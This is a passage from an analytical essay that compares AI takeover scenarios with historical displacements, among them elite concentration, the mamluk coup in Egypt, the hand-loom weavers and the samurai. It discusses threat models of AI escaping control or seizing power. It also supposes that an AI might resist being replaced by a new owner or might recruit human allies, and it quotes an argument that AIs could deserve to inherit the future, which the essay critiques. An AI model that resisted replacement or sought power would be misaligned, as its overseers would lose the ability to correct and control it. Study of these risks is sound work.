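The demand that companies answer for their agents fits another of Margaryan's objections to Harari. Margaryan argues that describing AI as a competitor takes agency away from individuals and assigns it to machines, when it actually passes to the people who design and control the machines, a point Margaryan cites from Thomas Fuchs. Margaryan thinks calling AI a collaborator is just as wrong, because both collaborators must be capable of moral responsibility. Calling AI a tool keeps attention on the person using it, although Margaryan warns that people can become too dependent on tools as well.

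Others have made similar complaints. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, accuses the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic of talking like passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the language people use about AI misdirects public concern. For example, saying only that the agents in the Hugging Face attack hacked another company is true but leaves out OpenAI's inadequate safeguards.

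However, calling something an agent does not necessarily excuse anyone. The law often holds principals responsible for their agents, as when an employer pays because a delivery driver carelessly injured someone on the job. Being responsible for something also doesn't mean being able to control it. We hold people liable for their dangerous dogs partly because dogs get loose. Margaryan gives a good reason to keep asking who built and deployed a system, but knowing who they are doesn't establish whether they will still be able to direct it.

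### Humans against humans

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also worries about the people behind AI, mainly about what they will do once they control it. He describes a television cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt gradually takes over the United States government. Carvalho suggests that the yogurt represents the human elite that AI will create, rather than AI itself, as most viewers would assume. In his view, the pressing problem is "Humans vs Humans in the wake of AI". He presents this as a *tail risk*, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and assumes that AI reaches human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

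The argument starts with why elites have shared their wealth at all. Industrialisation destroyed traditional ways of life and brought the threat of socialist revolution. According to Carvalho, advanced economies tried to prevent revolution by building welfare states with pensions, unemployment insurance, and public schools and health care. He also says, as Duvenaud does, that elites depended on the rest of the population for work and defence.

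Suppose a government spends 30 on schools and hospitals, and the healthier, better-trained workforce pays 50 more in tax. Even thoroughly selfish ministers would spend the money. If machines do the work, the extra tax revenue falls to almost nothing, and only voters, conscience or the fear of an uprising will keep the schools open. If machines also do the policing and fighting, the ministers have much less reason to fear an uprising.

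Elites might stop needing workers long before they stop needing soldiers. If AI replaced most office staff but the army was still human, rulers would have to keep the soldiers loyal, and many soldiers would have unemployed parents and siblings. Carvalho's scenario therefore requires capable robots as well as software. It also concerns the military, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out.

Under these conditions, Carvalho argues, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that people often propose as the answer to unemployment caused by AI. They might retreat into "isolated palace households" and eventually see no reason for the rest of humanity to exist.

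This last part goes well beyond the economics. A society can lose its selfish reason to support people without gaining a reason to abandon them, and societies already look after many people who will never work again. Carvalho recognises that democratic institutions rest on empathy and national identity as well as mutual dependence, but expects all of these bonds to break. It is easy to see why dependence would disappear when machines do the work, but much less clear why empathy would disappear too.

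### Three ways the damage could grow

Carvalho describes three mechanisms that could amplify AI's effects. One is the breakdown of mutual dependence. Another is economic concentration, in which governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment, which helps them buy up much of the energy industry, logistics and other sectors. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole". The companies also become partners of the state because AI matters so much to national security. They could then cripple a country by cutting off its access to AI, much as a national strike does, or ruin a firm they disliked.

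Carvalho acknowledges that concentration depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones, which counts against a lasting monopoly on the models themselves. The leading companies might still dominate if they alone could afford the computers to run millions of copies.

The remaining mechanism is a collapse in human productivity. Like the breakdown of mutual dependence, it does not require a monopoly. Carvalho thinks human performance, which forecasters usually treat as fixed, may decline because people who expect to lose to machines will put less effort into learning and will see fewer successful people to imitate. If hardly anyone trains as a translator, for example, the best human translators in thirty years may be worse than today's. Machines could then overtake people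 even in jobs where people would otherwise have kept an advantage.

Carvalho's argument, if right, also undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about work. People learn to judge legal briefs and computer programs largely by writing them. A generation that had only supervised AI might not be good at judging them.

Given these mechanisms, Carvalho doubts the usual optimism about growth, because output could shrink if machines replaced people. He also doubts the usual precedents, and thinks that what colonialism did to indigenous societies may be a better guide than earlier automation.

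### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, reaches a similar conclusion and, like Kulveit and colleagues, draws a comparison with oil states. Economists speak of a "resource curse" when a country's mineral wealth leaves most of its people no better off, or even worse off. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI would likewise gain little by educating people or keeping them productive, and so would have reason to stop investing in them even without malice. They recommend spreading AI that makes ordinary people more productive, so that people remain worth investing in.

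Norway has oil and has remained a democracy, which is as much a problem for this version of the comparison as for the earlier one. But the comparison may also understate the effect of AI, because oil states still hire engineers, soldiers and servants, often from abroad, and a general substitute for human labor could do those jobs too.

### Whether the owners would be obeyed

Unlike an oil well, an AI system might disobey its owner, and a few owners can hold power only while their systems obey. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their best few AIs, about ten minds would "get to decide almost everything". Developers do not yet know how to specify the values of those minds, so Kokotajlo says that "right now, nobody" chooses those values.

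Concentration makes this problem worse for the owners. In a company with 10,000 employees, many people might notice that something is wrong and refuse to take part, whereas a million copies of one model may all share the same flaw. An elite that had dismissed its workers and disbanded its army would have nobody to help if it lost control of its machines. The Hugging Face attack was a small example of ownership without control, though Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that ordinary precautions would have prevented it.

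Carvalho does not deny that AI might escape control, but he warns against worrying about this "to the exclusion of all else", because tyranny by the people who control AI may not be much better. That is a good reason to study both dangers, but the elite in his scenario wins only if somebody first solves the problem that Kokotajlo describes.

This camp's view is harder to test. Carvalho describes an unlikely disaster, so decades without one would not refute him, and he allows that progress may slow and AI may turn out much like earlier automation. The concentration mechanism would fail if competitors could catch up cheaply. Carvalho offers no comparable test for his claim about elites, but the argument implies that it would be wrong if machines did nearly all of a country's work and fighting and its leaders still paid for schools and pensions and held free elections. The claim that a few people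 would win would also be wrong if AI systems took control of their owners' wealth and the owners could not get it back.

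## The case that agents have displaced their makers before

Many servants have turned on their masters, and some people think AI agents would do the same. Children, hired soldiers and perhaps even companies have pursued goals that the people who raised, hired or founded them did not choose.

### Descendants

In *AI is Acceleration*, the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson (2026) argues that most complaints about AI are really about the future, which AI would only bring sooner. He discusses seven of these complaints, including the fear that AI will escape our control.

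Hanson says that descendants have consistently become more capable than their living ancestors, and eventually strong enough to win most conflicts with them. Descendants have also changed their values, whether or not their ancestors approved, and their ancestors usually made great sacrifices for them anyway. Longer lives and faster cultural change haven't stopped this pattern, and people with very different values now live side by side. Hanson thinks AIs will "literally be descended from us" and inherit many of our features, so we should expect them to change their priorities too, and to win conflicts with us. To prevent this, ancestors would have to acquire "unprecedented powers over descendants".

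In Hanson's view, every generation loses control of the next, so it would be new for one to keep its own values in charge forever. People who say that AI breaks with the past instead treat human control as normal and its loss as new.

Hanson gives no figures for how often the young win, and the old often do well. In many rich countries they own much of the wealth and vote in large numbers. Their values tend to lose because they die, and younger people inherit their houses and outvote them. By contrast, people who lost a conflict with AI might live for decades under the winners. Children also have reasons to treat their parents decently, such as affection and the knowledge that they will grow old themselves. An AI trained on human writing inherits our languages and perhaps some of our habits of thought, but nobody knows whether it inherits those reasons.

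Hanson also treats the present as an exception when he forecasts wages. He says that over the last thousand years people became much faster at increasing their wealth but not much faster at increasing their numbers, so wealth per person rose. He expects that rise to end when somebody finds a quicker way to produce workers, and copying an AI is far quicker than raising a child. Once AIs can do nearly all human work, he expects human wages to fall to the *subsistence level* of an AI, which is the cost of keeping one running.

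Suppose an AI bookkeeper costs $1 an hour to run and a human bookkeeper needs $8 an hour to live on. As long as an hour of bookkeeping sells for more than $1, running another copy is profitable, and the extra copies push the price down towards $1. A person could still find work at that wage but could not live on it.

The forecast depends on AI being a general substitute and on there being enough chips and electricity to run all those copies. If chips were scarce, AI work would stay more expensive and the chips' owners would collect the difference. Hanson sensibly advises people to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs, but this assumes that insurers will still pay people who have nothing left to sell.

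### Whether successors could deserve to win

Hanson presents succession as something to expect. Beren Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares future humans to the landed aristocracy. A commenter on the essay thought that people would probably lose power even if governments passed strict rules to control AI, but that this would not necessarily be bad if it happened peacefully.

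The commenter wrote that eighteenth-century aristocrats could have tried to stop the Industrial Revolution and might have kept their dominance for a few more decades. But they were individuals with different interests. Many gained from industrial reforms, and some became industrialists. Over time they came to care more about other people's welfare than about the supremacy of their class. People today could likewise enjoy what AI brings them and come to regard sophisticated AI agents as people. They might even join the AIs by uploading their minds to computers. Anyone who thought that AIs deserved to inherit the future, as children do, would then find much less to regret. The commenter admitted that this view is extremely unpopular but expected it to spread.

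Other readers were unimpressed. One asked whether this was simply "advance capitulation to whoever takes over" and, if so, whether they could have all the commenter's stuff, since the commenter could always learn to value them more. Another objected that if we change our values to favour whoever controls the future, their takeover becomes desirable by definition, but we could make ourselves happy with anything in the same way. In response to the prediction that the view would spread, a reader said it probably would, but mostly among the AIs, since those who take over are usually glad they did. The reader thought the important question was whether AIs would care about us, which seemed less likely if we didn't seem to care ourselves.

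These objections defeat part of the commenter's case. The fact that people will eventually like an outcome is no reason to bring it about. But the commenter also suggests that AIs may matter morally, and this doesn't depend on who wins. Farm workers had lives that could go well or badly long before they had the vote, and that was a good reason to give it to them. If some AIs have such lives, we owe them consideration even if they never gain any power. AIs without such lives would not benefit from being given control of the future. Hanson points out that we have almost no data about which physical systems are conscious, so giving way to AI on these grounds would mean risking a great deal on a guess. We could also owe AIs consideration without owing them control, just as parents owe their children a lot but don't have to give them the house they all live in.

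The point that aristocrats were individuals helps explain why a class may fail to defend itself, since each member can gain from changes that weaken the class as a whole. It is weaker as a justification. An aristocrat who gave way could still become an industrialist, but uploading, which is meant to offer people a similar way out, is not yet possible.

### The slave soldiers of Egypt

The Mamluks of medieval Egypt are a closer precedent for AI than the industrialists are. Rulers acquired and trained the Mamluks for a purpose, whereas nobody designed the industrialists to serve the aristocracy.

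A *mamluk* (Arabic for "owned") was a slave, typically one bought by a ruler or commander to serve as a soldier. The Abbasid caliphs began building mamluk armies in the ninth century, and many other Muslim rulers copied them. By the thirteenth century the Ayyubids, the family of Saladin, were using mamluks in both Egypt and Syria. Merchants bought boys abroad, many of them Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea. The boys trained as soldiers, became Muslims and normally gained their freedom. The most successful became *amirs*, or commanders, and received grants of land revenue to support themselves and their troops. Lev (2023), in *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah*, describes a senior amir who, it turned out shortly before his death, had never been freed. The sultan bought him and set him free.

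*Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes, 2018) explains that several rules kept these men dependent on the state. Mamluks had to come from abroad, so they had no relatives or old neighbours in Egypt. They preferred to speak their own language and mostly married slave women from their countries of origin. Their sons could not become mamluks. The state could take back their land grants, and their children had no direct right to inherit them. In theory, a soldier with no local ties and nothing to leave his children would have little reason to build a power base of his own.

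However, Blaydes is describing Egypt after mamluks had taken power, and it is unclear how strictly the Ayyubids had enforced such rules. Lev cites a fourteenth-century chronicler, not always reliable, who wrote that when a mamluk of Sultan al-Salih Ayyub died, his land grant went to his son.

Most of al-Salih's mamluks deserted him when he lost Damascus, shortly before he became sultan of Egypt in 1240, though retellings sometimes describe the mamluks as perfectly obedient until they revolted. Lev wonders why al-Salih kept buying mamluks after the desertion.

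Al-Salih died in November 1249, during an invasion by crusaders under Louis IX of France. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had been his slave, helped conceal the death while messengers fetched his son Turanshah from what is now south-eastern Turkey. By April 1250 the Egyptians had defeated the crusaders and captured Louis.

*Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate* (El-Merheb, 2024) describes how Turanshah then alienated nearly everyone who had served his father. He gave the best posts to followers he had brought with him, dismissed experienced commanders and demanded that Shajar al-Durr return money and jewels. He had promised Alexandria to Aqtay, the leader of a mamluk regiment called the Bahriyya, but did not hand it over. When drunk, he reportedly sliced the tops off candles with his sword and shouted that he would do the same to the Bahriyya. He was about to make a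 deal with Louis that would have left him free to purge his father's men.

On 2 May, after a banquet in the army camp, a mamluk called Baybars struck Turanshah with a sword but only wounded him. Turanshah publicly blamed the Bahriyya, who now feared for their lives and decided to kill him. He fled to a wooden tower, and they surrounded it and threatened to burn it down. He came out after Aqtay promised him safety, and offered Aqtay Alexandria after all, but Aqtay didn't believe him. Turanshah ran for the Nile, but Baybars caught up with him and killed him.

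The free commanders did nothing to save him, although one of them, Husam al-Din, had a considerable force of cavalry nearby. The chronicler Ibn Wasil, a close friend of Husam al-Din, wrote that the mamluks had stopped the commanders by telling them the sultan was already dead. Another chronicler, Ibn al-Khazraji, described a plot by 23 people, including influential members of al-Salih's circle, and wrote that officers calmed the troops by saying the attack was for the best. El-Merheb suspects a joint coup, partly because the mamluks and al-Salih's other commanders agreed so quickly on how to share power. They made Shajar al-Durr sultan. After several others turned down the job of governing on her behalf, they gave it to Aybak, a former mamluk of al-Salih.

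The mamluks overthrew the heir of the man who had bought them, not the man himself. The heir had threatened them, and free men with grievances of their own let them kill him. An AI that served its developer faithfully might likewise resist whoever took over the company, especially if the newcomer planned to replace the AI. An AI that tried to seize power might also find human allies who cared more about defeating a rival than about keeping humans in charge.

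The transfer of power that followed was turbulent. Shajar al-Durr had to marry Aybak, who ruled alongside a six-year-old Ayyubid prince and later imprisoned the boy. In 1254 Aybak had Aqtay murdered, and most of the Bahriyya fled to Syria. Shajar al-Durr had Aybak killed in 1257 and was killed for it. Baybars became sultan in 1260, after years of fighting for one prince after another and a plot that killed the previous sultan. Lev calls the mamluk regiments of that decade "rootless desperados". He also doubts Ibn Wasil's claim that the Bahriyya had turned the decisive battle against the French, because the claim suited Ibn Wasil's portrayal of the mamluks as al-Salih's true heirs.

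Disunity among AI systems may be less of a safeguard than it seems. The mamluks fought one another constantly and still ended up in power, partly because the Ayyubids were also divided. AI systems might likewise gain power without being the single system, or the perfectly coordinated group, that people who worry about AI often imagine.

Once mamluks ruled Egypt, they bought and trained the next generation of mamluks themselves. This part of their history most resembles AI systems building their own successors, but family ties complicate the comparison. *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate* (Levanoni, 1994) cites the historian David Ayalon's point that a single dynasty, founded by the former mamluk Qalawun, ruled for most of the sultanate's early period. Sultans' sons often inherited the throne, even though the rules kept the sons of mamluks out of the military elite.

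The state also lost wealth. Blaydes compared land surveys from the late fourteenth and late fifteenth centuries. The share of farmland that the state granted to its soldiers fell, while the share in religious endowments rose, because wealthy people used endowments to keep property out of the state's reach. Blaydes blames this partly on the rule that mamluks could not pass on their status, which gave them little reason to care what happened to the regime after their deaths and a strong temptation to take what they could from it for their families. With less land to pay its army, the state became vulnerable to invasion, and it fell in 1517.

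The mamluks' system decayed partly because they were mortal and had children. An AI might have neither weakness, and it wouldn't need merchants to bring it recruits if it could copy itself.

One coup tells us little about how likely coups are, because anyone looking for a precedent for an AI takeover will naturally pick a case in which the servants won. Rulers across the Muslim world used slave soldiers for nearly a thousand years, which they would hardly have done if every such army had promptly overthrown them.

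It also matters that the mamluks displaced a ruling family, not ordinary Egyptians, who had not governed the country before 1250 and did not afterwards. The new rulers depended on ordinary Egyptians because farming produced most of the state's wealth. In the terms used for other technologies, this displacement had human winners, the mamluks.

### States and corporations

David Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people have been building superhuman artificial agents since the seventeenth century, first as modern states and later as corporations.

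Runciman begins with a seventeenth-century image of the state as a giant artificial man. He defines such an agent by its ability to act in the world, which does not require understanding. A thermostat turns on the heating without knowing why. A state can borrow money for fifty years, and its citizens will still be repaying the debt after every minister who approved it has died. Runciman is wary of saying that groups have minds of their own, because people have used that idea to silence individuals. But he doubts that we can explain the power of modern states and corporations just by adding up what their members think and do.

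Runciman also considers them machine-like because people can reproduce the basic design almost anywhere. Denmark and South Korea share it and are both prosperous, though they have little else in common. He doesn't regard ancient Rome as a robot, despite its enormous power, because earlier societies found it very hard to transplant their institutions.

Futurists use "the Singularity" for a point at which AI transforms human life. Runciman uses "First Singularity" for an earlier transformation that states and corporations helped to bring about. Over the past two centuries, economic growth took off after millennia of near-stagnation, and life expectancy more than doubled. States and corporations were also responsible for global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage, and they now have the power to kill us all.

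If Runciman is right, people gave up a good deal of control long before anyone built a computer. This challenges the idea that humanity is firmly in charge today and would lose control only if AI took over. Margaryan worries that calling AI an agent excuses the people behind it. Runciman has nearly the opposite worry about states and corporations, that if we treat them as mere extensions of ourselves, we won't hold them responsible for the choices they make on our behalf.

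But states and corporations have always had to act through people, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is why these institutions have served people tolerably well. A government can't fire on a crowd unless its soldiers are willing to shoot, and a company can't hide a safety report unless the engineers who wrote it stay silent. The need for people's cooperation has often failed to restrain these institutions, as the wars show.

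Runciman acknowledges that states and corporations have so far been unable to escape entirely from their "human origins and make-up", but writes that thinking machines may change this. He fears that all three could cooperate and exclude people from their considerations. He thinks people will have little power over the outcome on their own, so they will need to side with whichever artificial agents give them "the best chance of still being us".

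Runciman's history therefore gives limited support to the view that AI agents are nothing new. It suggests that AI could remove the human parts from agents that are already very powerful. Kulveit and colleagues fear much the same thing and treat it as a break with the past.

### Whether the agents could do without people

Unlike the AI that people fear, the agents in these precedents still needed people, shared their biology or consisted of them.

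| | Needed people? | Shared human biology? | Consisted of people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants | Yes, first as parents and later as fellow workers | Yes | Yes |
| Mamluks | Yes, as farmers, taxpayers and new recruits | Yes | Yes |
| States and corporations | Yes, as staff, soldiers, taxpayers and customers | Only through their members | Largely |
| Autonomous, general AI | At first, to build and maintain its machines, but perhaps not later | No | No |

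Being needed gives people only limited protection, as American slavery showed. Sharing their rulers' biology also helps. The mamluks needed the same food, water and climate as the Egyptians they ruled, so they could not have made the country uninhabitable for farmers without ruining it for themselves. They also grew old and died, which regularly gave their rivals another chance. An AI could run for as long as people or machines replaced its hardware, and it might want land and energy for purposes that are useless to us.

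Human agents have often pursued their own goals, and some have taken their principals' place despite elaborate efforts to keep them loyal, so the argument that AI cannot be compared with anything because it is an agent is too broad. As long as AI depends on people to make its chips and run its power stations, the mamluks are a reasonable guide to how it might gain power, for example through a disputed succession or with the help of discontented insiders.

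These precedents are a much worse guide to how people would live after a displacement. Egyptians went on farming under the mamluks because the mamluks needed the harvest. An AI that could do all its own work would have no such need, and whether it left people with enough to live on would depend on its goals, or on whether anyone could still restrain it. None of the precedents includes an agent that could do without people, so AI would be unprecedented in that respect.

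## Who won and who lost in past displacements

The mamluks took Egypt from other people, and in the other displacements that historians describe, some human group also came out ahead. People who expect human winners from AI rely heavily on that pattern. This section tests it against four cases, which are the hand-loom weavers of England, the British landed aristocracy, the samurai of Japan, and the peoples whom European empires conquered. In each case it matters who lost, who gained, what work people still had to do with the new technology, where the losers went and how long the change took.

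### The hand-loom weavers

Spinning machines made Britain's hand-loom weavers prosperous before power looms ruined them. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and 300 hours by about 1795. Cheaper yarn meant more work for weavers, who still wove nearly all of it by hand, mostly at home. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) estimates that Britain had 37,000 hand-loom cotton weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. Between 1793 and 1817, they earned on average 93% more than they would have if their pay had kept its old relation to a building labourer's.

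Allen argues that this prosperity led to the power loom. The first commercially successful design, patented by William Horrocks in 1802, averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good hand weaver managed 65. It could compete because mill owners ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women to mind it for less than hand weavers earned. A new dressing machine also prepared the yarn so that one weaver could mind two looms. Even with these advantages, Allen calculates that the loom had to average 33 passes a minute to cover its costs. If weavers had still been as poorly paid as in the 1770s, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have had to average about 70, a speed engineers did not reach until around 1820.

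The history of Irish linen supports the argument. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but manufacturers in Ulster kept using hand looms as long as wages were low. They switched after the famine of the 1840s made workers scarce.

Acemoglu and Johnson report that a hand-loom weaver's weekly wage fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. A week's earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds twenty years later. Weavers had reputedly worked four days a week in the good years, but by the 1830s many worked six days of 14 to 16 hours. Some of this evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning Parliament and had reason to exaggerate, although witnesses with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts.

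The power loom can't explain the whole fall in hand weavers' wages. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, says the deterioration began when factory weaving machines became dominant. But by Allen's figures, machines wove only about 10% of British cotton cloth in 1820, when wages had already collapsed. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of hand weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820, so they were also undercutting one another. The machines, which wove 95% of the cloth by 1845, probably did more to prevent a recovery than to cause the collapse.

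Few weavers could follow the work into the mills. In 1820 there were only about 11,000 factory jobs in weaving, and women did most of them. The historian David Landes thought many men were too attached to their independence to accept factory discipline. That may partly explain it, but other work was scarce too. According to the Open University's *Alas Poor Weavers*, perhaps 50% to 75% of hand-loom weavers were short of work or had none during the slump of 1825–27.

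Parliament considered sending some handloom weavers abroad. The Select Committee on Emigration's 1827 report, *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, found other trades too full to take them in. The committee backed a plan to raise £75,000, about £60 a family, to settle just over 1,200 families in the North American colonies. The plan would have helped between 6,000 and 7,000 people, a small fraction of those in trouble. The number of hand weavers fell by more than half only later, from 188,000 in 1835 to 60,000 in 1845.

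Some textile workers fought back by breaking machines. The Luddite attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the following year, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. Many Luddites were stocking knitters or cloth finishers, but they also threatened weaving machinery. Randall, in *Engines of Mischief*, cites a letter of April 1812 that targeted dressing machines, the invention that made the early power loom profitable, according to Allen's figures.

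The government sent about 13,000 troops, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, and made machine-breaking a capital crime. In January 1813 it hanged 17 men at York. At Rawfolds in Yorkshire, a mill owner and a few soldiers held off about 150 attackers, two of whom died, according to The Victorian Web. The mill owners therefore depended on other people to win, and owning the machines would have been worth much less if the soldiers had refused to fight.

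The main winners were mill owners and everyone who bought cheap cotton. Inventors' fortunes varied more. Edmund Cartwright, who designed the first power loom, spent about £30,000 on it without producing a profitable version, and got £10,000 back from Parliament. Samuel Crompton, who invented a much improved spinning machine, died poor, while Richard Arkwright grew very rich from spinning. Cotton factory workers gained little at first, and their real wages fell by about 10% between 1806 and 1820.

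The weavers' case also shows that one displacement can be a poor guide to the next. In the cotton districts, workers who lost their jobs to spinning machines in the 1770s and 1780s soon found others, often as weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who wrote that many economists of the day generalised from this experience and expected new machinery to be similarly painless everywhere. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had added a chapter to his main work saying he had changed his mind. Spinners had been able to become weavers because nobody had yet mechanised weaving, but the weavers had no comparable trade to move into.

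### How long wages lagged behind

In Britain as a whole, wage growth lagged behind output growth for about two generations. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers just as that period was ending.

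Allen argues that new technology made machines and factories more profitable, so a larger share of income went to their owners, who reinvested much of it. By the middle of the century they had built as many machines and factories as the new technology required, and further investment raised wages. The rise in wages depended on workers and machines being more useful together than apart. If mills could have run themselves, building more of them would not have forced owners to compete for workers.

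Crafts, the economic historian who warned against treating the Industrial Revolution as a template, thinks the pause was much milder. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he points out that a wage can be adjusted for the price of what workers buy, which matters for their standard of living, or for the price of what they make, which matters for how the income from making it is divided. If a cotton worker's wage and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves, the worker can buy no more bread than before, but the employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay the wage.

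Crafts calculated labour's share of national income using the prices of what Britain produced, and found that it rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Allen had estimated that it fell to 44%. Crafts agrees that living standards improved slowly, by less than 12% between 1770 and 1820, but blames slow productivity growth more than greedy industrialists. He writes that economists "must look elsewhere" for a case of rapid labour-saving technology badly hurting labour's share.

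Crafts has newer data, and his correction makes the comparison with AI both somewhat less alarming and less reassuring. If productivity grew slowly, Britain's eventual recovery is weak evidence of what would happen if machines improved fast.

Hand weavers did badly on either set of figures. A hand weaver aged 20 in 1806 would have been about 54 when wages in general began to rise. By mid-century, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver.

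### The landowners

On Crafts's figures, profits rose from about 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860. This increase came mainly at the expense of land rents, so industrialists gained more from the aristocracy than from workers.

For most of that time, landowners lost only in relative terms. According to Allen's 2009 paper, rents rose slowly in real terms from 1760 until the late nineteenth century, while their share of national income fell. Much of the new wealth came from mills, mines, banks and railways, and landowners with coal seams or fields on the edge of a growing city did very well out of industrialisation.

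Landowners' political power declined more visibly. They dominated eighteenth-century politics, and before 1832 fewer than 10% of British men could vote. The Reform Act of that year gave factory owners more of a voice, and later acts gave their workers the vote. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept food prices high by restricting grain imports. Landowners still filled both houses of Parliament when these changes passed, so the aristocracy voted away some of its own advantages, though under considerable pressure.

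After about 1870, railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Britain. Wheat prices fell, which hurt landlords and farmers but raised the real wages of everyone who bought bread. The landlords and farmers seem to have lost out despite managing their land competently. Critics have accused them of responding badly, but Hunt and Pam (2003), in *Managerial failure in late Victorian Britain*, looked at how they used different soils at different distances from urban markets and found no sign of serious mismanagement.

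Historians disagree about when the aristocracy became poorer in absolute terms. The best-known account is David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*. According to Bentley's review, *Babbled of green fields* (1990), the book starts from the claim that the aristocracy "went broke" in the last two decades of Queen Victoria's reign. Huge sales of land followed between 1910 and 1922.

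Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, tested this sort of account against records of what hereditary peers left when they died. They found that the peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War and was unrelated to the price of farmland. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, average wealth peaked at more than £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century and later fell to about £5 million. Bond and Morton's earlier article, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), challenged the older view that aristocrats declined because they lived off rents, spent lavishly and looked down on commerce. Bond and Morton think the peers largely followed the rest of the rich, whose share of the country's wealth also shrank over the twentieth century.

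Even this decline may be partly an illusion. In the 1950s the top tax rate on estates was around 80%, so wealthy families had a strong incentive to hide property or give it away before they died. Other research, on wills from 1858 onward, suggests that wealth kept passing down English families about as strongly as ever, through two world wars and the creation of the welfare state.

The loss of deference is harder to doubt. Lawrence Stone, reviewing Cannadine's book in the London Review of Books, wrote that members of the landed class had gone from "haughty idols" to tourist guides. Most hereditary peers kept their seats in the House of Lords until 1999.

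The aristocracy's decline is therefore only a limited warning to people who hope to live off their ownership of AI. Technology mainly reduced the aristocracy's relative wealth and its power. If Bond and Morton are right, most of the absolute loss came later, for reasons that also affected other rich people. The displaced landowners had a century to adjust and lived comfortably while they did.

### The samurai

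The samurai lost their position much faster. They and their families made up roughly 5% of Japan's population, and most lived on hereditary stipends from their lords. In 1868 samurai from a few domains, chiefly Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogun's government and set up a new one in the emperor's name. Within eight years the new government had abolished nearly all the privileges that set samurai apart from commoners.

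A law of 1873 made young men of every class liable for military service, which ended the samurai's claim to be the country's warriors. The government also wanted to stop paying samurai stipends, which took up a large part of its budget. It offered to buy out some of the stipends in 1873, and in 1876 it forced the remaining holders to exchange theirs for interest-bearing bonds. Poorer samurai received bonds worth more years of income than the great lords did, but the interest was seldom enough to live on, and inflation soon reduced its value. Also in 1876, the government banned most people from wearing swords in public.

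Carvalho mentions the samurai in a footnote as a milder example than colonial conquest. He writes that the most skilled swordsmen in the world were eventually no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery. He is right, as the events of 1877 illustrate. Saigō Takamori, who had helped lead the revolution of 1868, led an uprising of discontented samurai in Satsuma, and a largely conscript army defeated them in about eight months.

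Guns alone don't explain when Japan abolished the samurai class. Firearms had reached Japan in the 1540s, and samurai had used them for generations. By the nineteenth century many samurai were clerks and administrators who had never fought. After American and European warships arrived in the 1850s, the country's new leaders decided that they needed a modern army and could not afford a hereditary one. They chose to stop paying the samurai, whom technology had made unnecessary.

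Many of these people were samurai themselves, who lost their stipends but gained control of the state. Yamagata Aritomo, the main architect of conscription, came from a low-ranking samurai family in Chōshū. Ōkubo Toshimichi, who pushed through much of the programme and helped crush Saigō's rebellion, had been friends with Saigō since childhood.

Other former samurai became officers, policemen, officials and schoolteachers, helped by an education that most Japanese people lacked. Many others failed at farming or trade, and "samurai business methods" became a Japanese expression for incompetence. The new system still needed educated people, which gave some of the displaced jobs and the ablest a reason to help dismantle their own class. This case supports the commenter's comparison of future humans to reforming aristocrats better than Britain's does, at least while new institutions still need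 people to run them.

### Conquered peoples

Carvalho's preferred precedent, colonialism, involved cultural devastation as well as material loss, because conquered peoples often lost the institutions and beliefs through which they had made sense of their lives. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay its author wrote with extensive help from AI, instead compares an artificial superintelligence with the conquerors Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru. Each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards.

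Thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities fought beside Cortés and his Spaniards because they hated Aztec rule, and Pizarro arrived as the Inca empire was emerging from a civil war. Smallpox killed many of the defenders. The essay mentions the alliances and the disease, but suggests that a superior AI could do the same with an even larger advantage in foresight. That is possible, but the conquests are better evidence that a divided society is vulnerable than that cleverness alone can defeat a united one.

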